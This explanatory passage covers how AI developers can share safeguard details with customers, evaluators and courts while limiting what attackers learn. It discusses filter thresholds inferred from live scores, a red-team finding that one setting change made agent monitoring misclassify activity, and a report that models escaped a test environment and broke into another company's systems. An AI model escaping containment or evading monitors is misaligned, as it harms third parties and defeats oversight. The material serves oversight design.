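Specialists can write those standard answers in advance and check that they do not reveal exploitable detail when combined. The answers need expiry dates, since a description of a filter may be wrong after the next update. They fail when a question does not quite match any of them and an employee improvises to be helpful. Sending such questions back to the specialists prevents improvising but slows the reply.

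Refusals can leak information too. If someone asks whether a filter covers each of ten subjects, and the desk confirms eight and declines to comment on two, the asker has a good idea of where the gaps are. To avoid this, the desk has to give the same refusal for all ten and take about as long over each. American agencies have used this approach since the 1970s, when the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had certain records about the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to raise a Soviet submarine. Man and colleagues' test of a filter for AI agents gives the approach some support, since attacks succeeded less often when the filter returned a fixed message than when it gave an explanation. However, a fixed refusal doesn't help an honest user who wants to know what went wrong.

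The tests described earlier suggest that support staff and AI support agents are safest when they never have access to sensitive safeguard details. Without that access, they have to refer more cases to specialists, whom attackers will then have more reason to deceive. The developer also has to remove any temporary access it grants in an emergency, or support staff will gradually be able to see everything again.

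### Three levels of access for evaluators

Standard answers may satisfy a customer with a questionnaire, but people who test safeguards need to see more. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels for outside evaluators, with each higher level including everything below it.

| Level | Access to the model | What evaluators learn about filters | Time |
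|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read replies, with filters on or off and with versions that have had no training to be harmless | Which safeguards exist, how the filters are built and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also train the model further on their own data and see the probabilities of possible next words | Also how the filters respond to each message | At least 20 business days |
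| AL3 | Also examine and change the model's internal workings | Also thresholds, the data used for safety training, and the filters themselves for separate testing | More than 20 business days |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe AL1 as "minimal information", but it reveals far more about filters than a public summary would. They include the architecture because they read the EU's code of practice as requiring evaluators to judge whether a developer's mitigations work.

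The order of the levels does not match the evidence on what helps attackers. Live scores are probably the most useful detail to an attacker, and an evaluator may already see them at AL2. Someone who sees one message pass with a score of 0.68 and another fail with 0.71 knows that the threshold lies between them, so withholding the threshold until AL3 achieves little. A developer that wants to protect the threshold at AL2 would have to show evaluators only whether the filter blocked each message. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list thresholds as mid-level information in one table but reserve them for AL3 in another.

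Anthropic has already given government testers live scores and descriptions of its safeguard architecture, so AL2 is realistic for a few trusted institutions. When the proposal appeared in January 2026, practice otherwise lagged behind it. No leading developer seemed to have told evaluators more about training data than AL1 requires, and no outsider had tested a closed model with the full view of its workings that AL3 offers. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week to test it.

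### Disclosure ladders

Access levels determine what an evaluator may see, but not what the developer can then say in public. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tie the claims researchers can make to how much of their evidence others can examine. Researchers who claim that a model is safe enough would normally publish their test prompts and methods. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel would examine the material and publish a statement on whether the evidence is adequate. If the panel cannot see the material either, the researchers may mention the result as background but may not use it to argue that a model is fit for release.

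This rule puts companies that choose secrecy at a disadvantage. A developer could keep its attack prompts private, but it could no longer cite a 99% success rate as proof that its filter works unless it showed the prompts to a reviewer. Companies could apply the same rule when answering customers, who now often get the percentage without the evidence.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a ladder with four rungs:

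- L0: publish everything the law allows
- L1: publish with sensitive passages removed, and record why
- L2: share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders
- L3: publish the existence of the material and the reason for holding it back, then release it later.

Delayed release suits a weakness that the developer is still repairing. A committee should approve a restriction only if it has written down who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level of restriction applies, and when to reconsider. Its members would sign a public log entry giving the level of restriction, the type of material and the date for reconsideration. Setting a date would help prevent redactions from staying in place long after the developer has fixed the problem.

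Nobody has shown that either ladder prevents leaks or satisfies readers. Both are proposals for research papers, and Navaie tested a scoring system on eight published papers, not the ladder itself. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also call for tiered disclosure in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 experts, which shows support for the idea but doesn't show that it works.

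### Reading rooms

Vetted outsiders can still lose or leak their copy of a document. A written report is also hard to verify without access to the systems it describes, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on internal deployments. A supervised reading room lets reviewers search the original material but makes it hard to take away.

Under the rules for Microsoft's data in the New York Times case, visitors search the data on a secured laptop in a room where they may not bring phones, cameras or drives. They type notes on a separate computer and copy them out at the end of the day under supervision. The notes can include the number of matches or the name of a file, but not the training data. Microsoft may watch from outside the room to prevent copying, and it must provide an unmonitored room nearby where visitors can talk and use the internet. A visitor who needs an extract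 for court saves it in a special folder. Microsoft then has seven business days to hand it over or object, and a judge can settle any dispute.

Other courts have approved or considered similar rooms for the training data of large models. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes a room with a computer cut off from the internet, for authors suing OpenAI in California. In a case against Anthropic, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) adds a file that lists the contents of the data and explains the format. Without that file, a reviewer could spend days working out where to look.

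#### What went wrong in San Francisco

An inspection room can satisfy security rules and still frustrate the people in it, as happened when the publishers inspected OpenAI's data. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and proposed a room in San Francisco where the publishers could search it themselves. The *Stipulation and Order* (2024) for this data barred OpenAI from unreasonably refusing to install the visitors' software.

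The publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), allege in a motion for sanctions that there were nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches they had started, and that its engineers later erased their programs and results from one machine. Lawyers and experts flew across the country for the inspections, then spent three more months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself. The publishers also allege that OpenAI had already searched for their articles and had hidden this for two years.

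OpenAI told the judge in August 2026 that the motion misrepresented events and treated routine practices in a large lawsuit as violations, according to Mealey's in *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). No ruling on the motion appears to be public. As of 2 November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the wider case needs a trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

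Automated redaction caused another dispute in the case. When OpenAI handed over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, it used an AI tool that made more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust", but News Plaintiffs quote a hearing transcript in which the judge called the data "unusable". A developer that uses software to redact its answers should have someone check that they still answer the question.

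#### What a reading room cannot do

Visitors can search only what the owner puts in the room. They cannot independently confirm that the data is complete or that it was used to train the model, so they have to rely on the owner's honesty.

A reading room also protects information better when there is too much of it to memorise. It therefore suits long test records and training data, which can run to billions of words. It does little to protect a threshold, because any visitor can remember that a filter blocks at 0.7.

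Courts sometimes require more than access in an inspection room. In the California authors' case, a judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over a complete dataset under a security plan that the court kept secret, as Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains. Handing over the data spares reviewers the travel and disruptions of on-site inspection, but creates a second copy that someone could steal.

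### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work in a developer's offices can also question staff and test live systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two such visits. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring that Anthropic uses for its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to examine it. METR thought this would have been very hard to notice without knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A questionnaire would not have revealed it, because Anthropic did not know about it.

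The other visit was less successful. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

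Neither visit tested the filters on a public product, but the method should work there too. Its main security risk is that visitors learn things by accident, such as by overhearing a conversation or seeing someone's screen. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, separate work areas, checks on whatever leaves the building and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must already wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

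### Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

Technical methods could let an outsider learn a test's result without seeing the filter. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted while programs use it, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. A filter test could run as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program, and both inspect it.
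2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is running, which both sides compare with the version they approved.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted filter, and the evaluator sends in encrypted test messages.
4. The program releases only the result they agreed on, such as the share of messages blocked.

The evaluator never sees the filter, and the developer cannot train the filter to pass the test because it never sees the test messages. Repeated tests can still leak details. If the evaluator runs 1,000 messages and then reruns 999 of them, the difference in the number blocked shows whether the filter blocked the message left out. The two sides therefore have to limit the number of tests as well as what each one releases.

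Cloud companies already run large language models in enclaves, mainly to protect customers' data from the cloud company's staff. There appears to be no public case of an outsider using an enclave to test a leading model's filters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that evaluation in enclaves still required every party to be online at the same time. Both sides must also trust the chipmaker, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, often by tampering with the hardware. Most importantly, an enclave can confirm which test program ran, but not that the developer loaded the same filter that protects its customers.

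A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you could convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. Your friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You then say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

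For a filter, the developer would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the filter and its threshold. The evaluator would then submit test messages, and the developer would return each decision with a mathematical proof that the fingerprinted filter had made it. This would prevent the developer from substituting a stricter filter during the test. The evaluator would still learn every decision, so with enough messages they could look for the boundary between what the filter allows and what it blocks, as an ordinary user can.

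In 2024, a team at the University of Waterloo reported that its system, zkLLM, could produce such a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 test messages would take 104 days on one such system. Smaller filters and faster methods would shorten this, but the proofs would have to become much more efficient for routine use on the largest models. A proof also cannot show that the test messages resemble real attacks. It cannot show that the filter with the published fingerprint is the one in service either, unless the developer also supplies proofs for live traffic.

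### A bank asks six questions

To see how these methods work together, suppose a bank wants to use a developer's model in its customer app and sends six questions about the safeguards. The desk has confirmed by phone that the bank's security officer sent them.

| Question | Public answer | Under a confidentiality agreement | By inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What categories do the filters cover? | The categories, with examples | Which ones apply to the bank's product | Not needed |
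| At what score do they block? | No figure, but a general policy on borderline cases | No figure, but a warning before changes that may affect the bank | The bank tests its own harmless messages and sees how many the filter blocks |
| How often are they wrong? | The share of harmless messages blocked, and how the developer measured it | The same figure for banking questions | An independent evaluator repeats the tests, including attacks, and states whether the developer's claims hold |
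| Where did the training data come from? | The summary required by the AI Act | Answers to specific concerns, such as whether it includes the bank's records | A reviewer searches for a few named sources in a reading room |
| Which staff can see the bank's data? | The types of job that allow access, and the general controls | The number of people in each job, and a summary of an outside audit | The bank sees a demonstration and the access records for its own account |
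| What incidents have there been? | Known incidents and what the developer changed | Repaired incidents that affected the bank's service | An independent evaluator checks whether serious weaknesses remain open for too long |

The bank should get the full list of categories because its staff need to know what the product will refuse, and an attacker could discover most of it by using the model. The list should not rank the categories by how well the filters work.

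The bank needs to know how many of its customers' questions the filter will block. Knowing the threshold would help little with this, and the bank can estimate the number without it. If it tests 3,000 typical harmless questions and the filter blocks none, it can be 95% confident that the filter blocks less than about 0.1% of such questions. (With no blocks in n tests, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.) The same calculation would not work for attacks, because attackers change their wording after each failure.

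Error rates need to be split for the same reason. The share of harmless messages blocked is useful to customers but of little use to attackers. Only the evaluator should see the share of attacks missed in each category, because it would show an attacker where to start.

A yes or no on whether the training data includes the bank's own records answers a legitimate worry. But a customer who could ask about any website could work out the list of sources one question at a time, so the reviewer may search for only a few sites.

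The bank also has a good reason to ask who can read its data, but it doesn't need employees' names or the login reset procedure, which could help an attacker a great deal. Disclosing an unrepaired weakness is even more dangerous, so the developer should describe a weakness to the bank only after repairing it.

The confidentiality agreement in the third column deters a real bank, which has money and a reputation to lose, but not someone who has invented a bank to make the inquiry. The developer also could not get the information back by suing, so the column contains nothing that would do serious damage if the bank leaked it. In the earlier formula, the identity check lowers p and the limits on each answer lower m.

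### Can companies choose their critics?

These controls fall mainly on honest people, because most people who ask are honest. A student at a little-known university has to prove more than an employee of a large bank, and may be refused without explanation. The controls also cause delays. Microsoft's reading room normally requires seven days' notice to install a visitor's software, which is longer than the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had for their entire test. Independent checks are already rare. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an outside replication, audit or attack test of its main claim.

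A developer that decides who passes its checks can also favour friendly reviewers. The risk grows if it can cancel a review. Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention contracts that would let developers withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. A company could use such a clause to keep a bad result from being published.

One option is to have an outside panel do the vetting. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a panel of five to seven members, all unaffiliated academics or staff of government AI institutes. Members would serve three-year terms and step aside from any case involving someone they had worked with in the previous five years. They would be hard to find because few people have the expertise, and many of those who do have ties to the developers. The proposed trial would cover at most five papers per conference.

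Compulsory audits do not fully solve the problem. Illinois's SB 315 calls for large developers to "retain" an independent auditor every year, which suggests that the company still picks the auditor. Even in nuclear inspections, a country has to consent to individual inspectors. A fair compromise might let a developer reject a reviewer for a stated reason, such as the reviewer working for a competitor, but have an outside body choose the replacement.

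Researchers also need a way to appeal. Under Navaie's proposal, anyone could argue that a restriction was too broad, that the committee was not independent, or that the restriction had passed its review date. A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then decide. This is much better than asking the people who made the original decision to reconsider it. However, the person who appeals may not know enough about the withheld material to argue against the decision. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators a specific reason whenever they deny access. An outside evaluator can test such a reason more easily than a student can.

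Deadlines stop a developer from refusing a request by delaying it, but they also put pressure on staff, as they did with the false requests for personal data. If the developer had to hand over the information automatically after a missed deadline, an impostor could get it by sending a questionnaire too long to process in time. If late cases went to an outside reviewer instead, an honest researcher would still get a decision, and an impostor would face another check.
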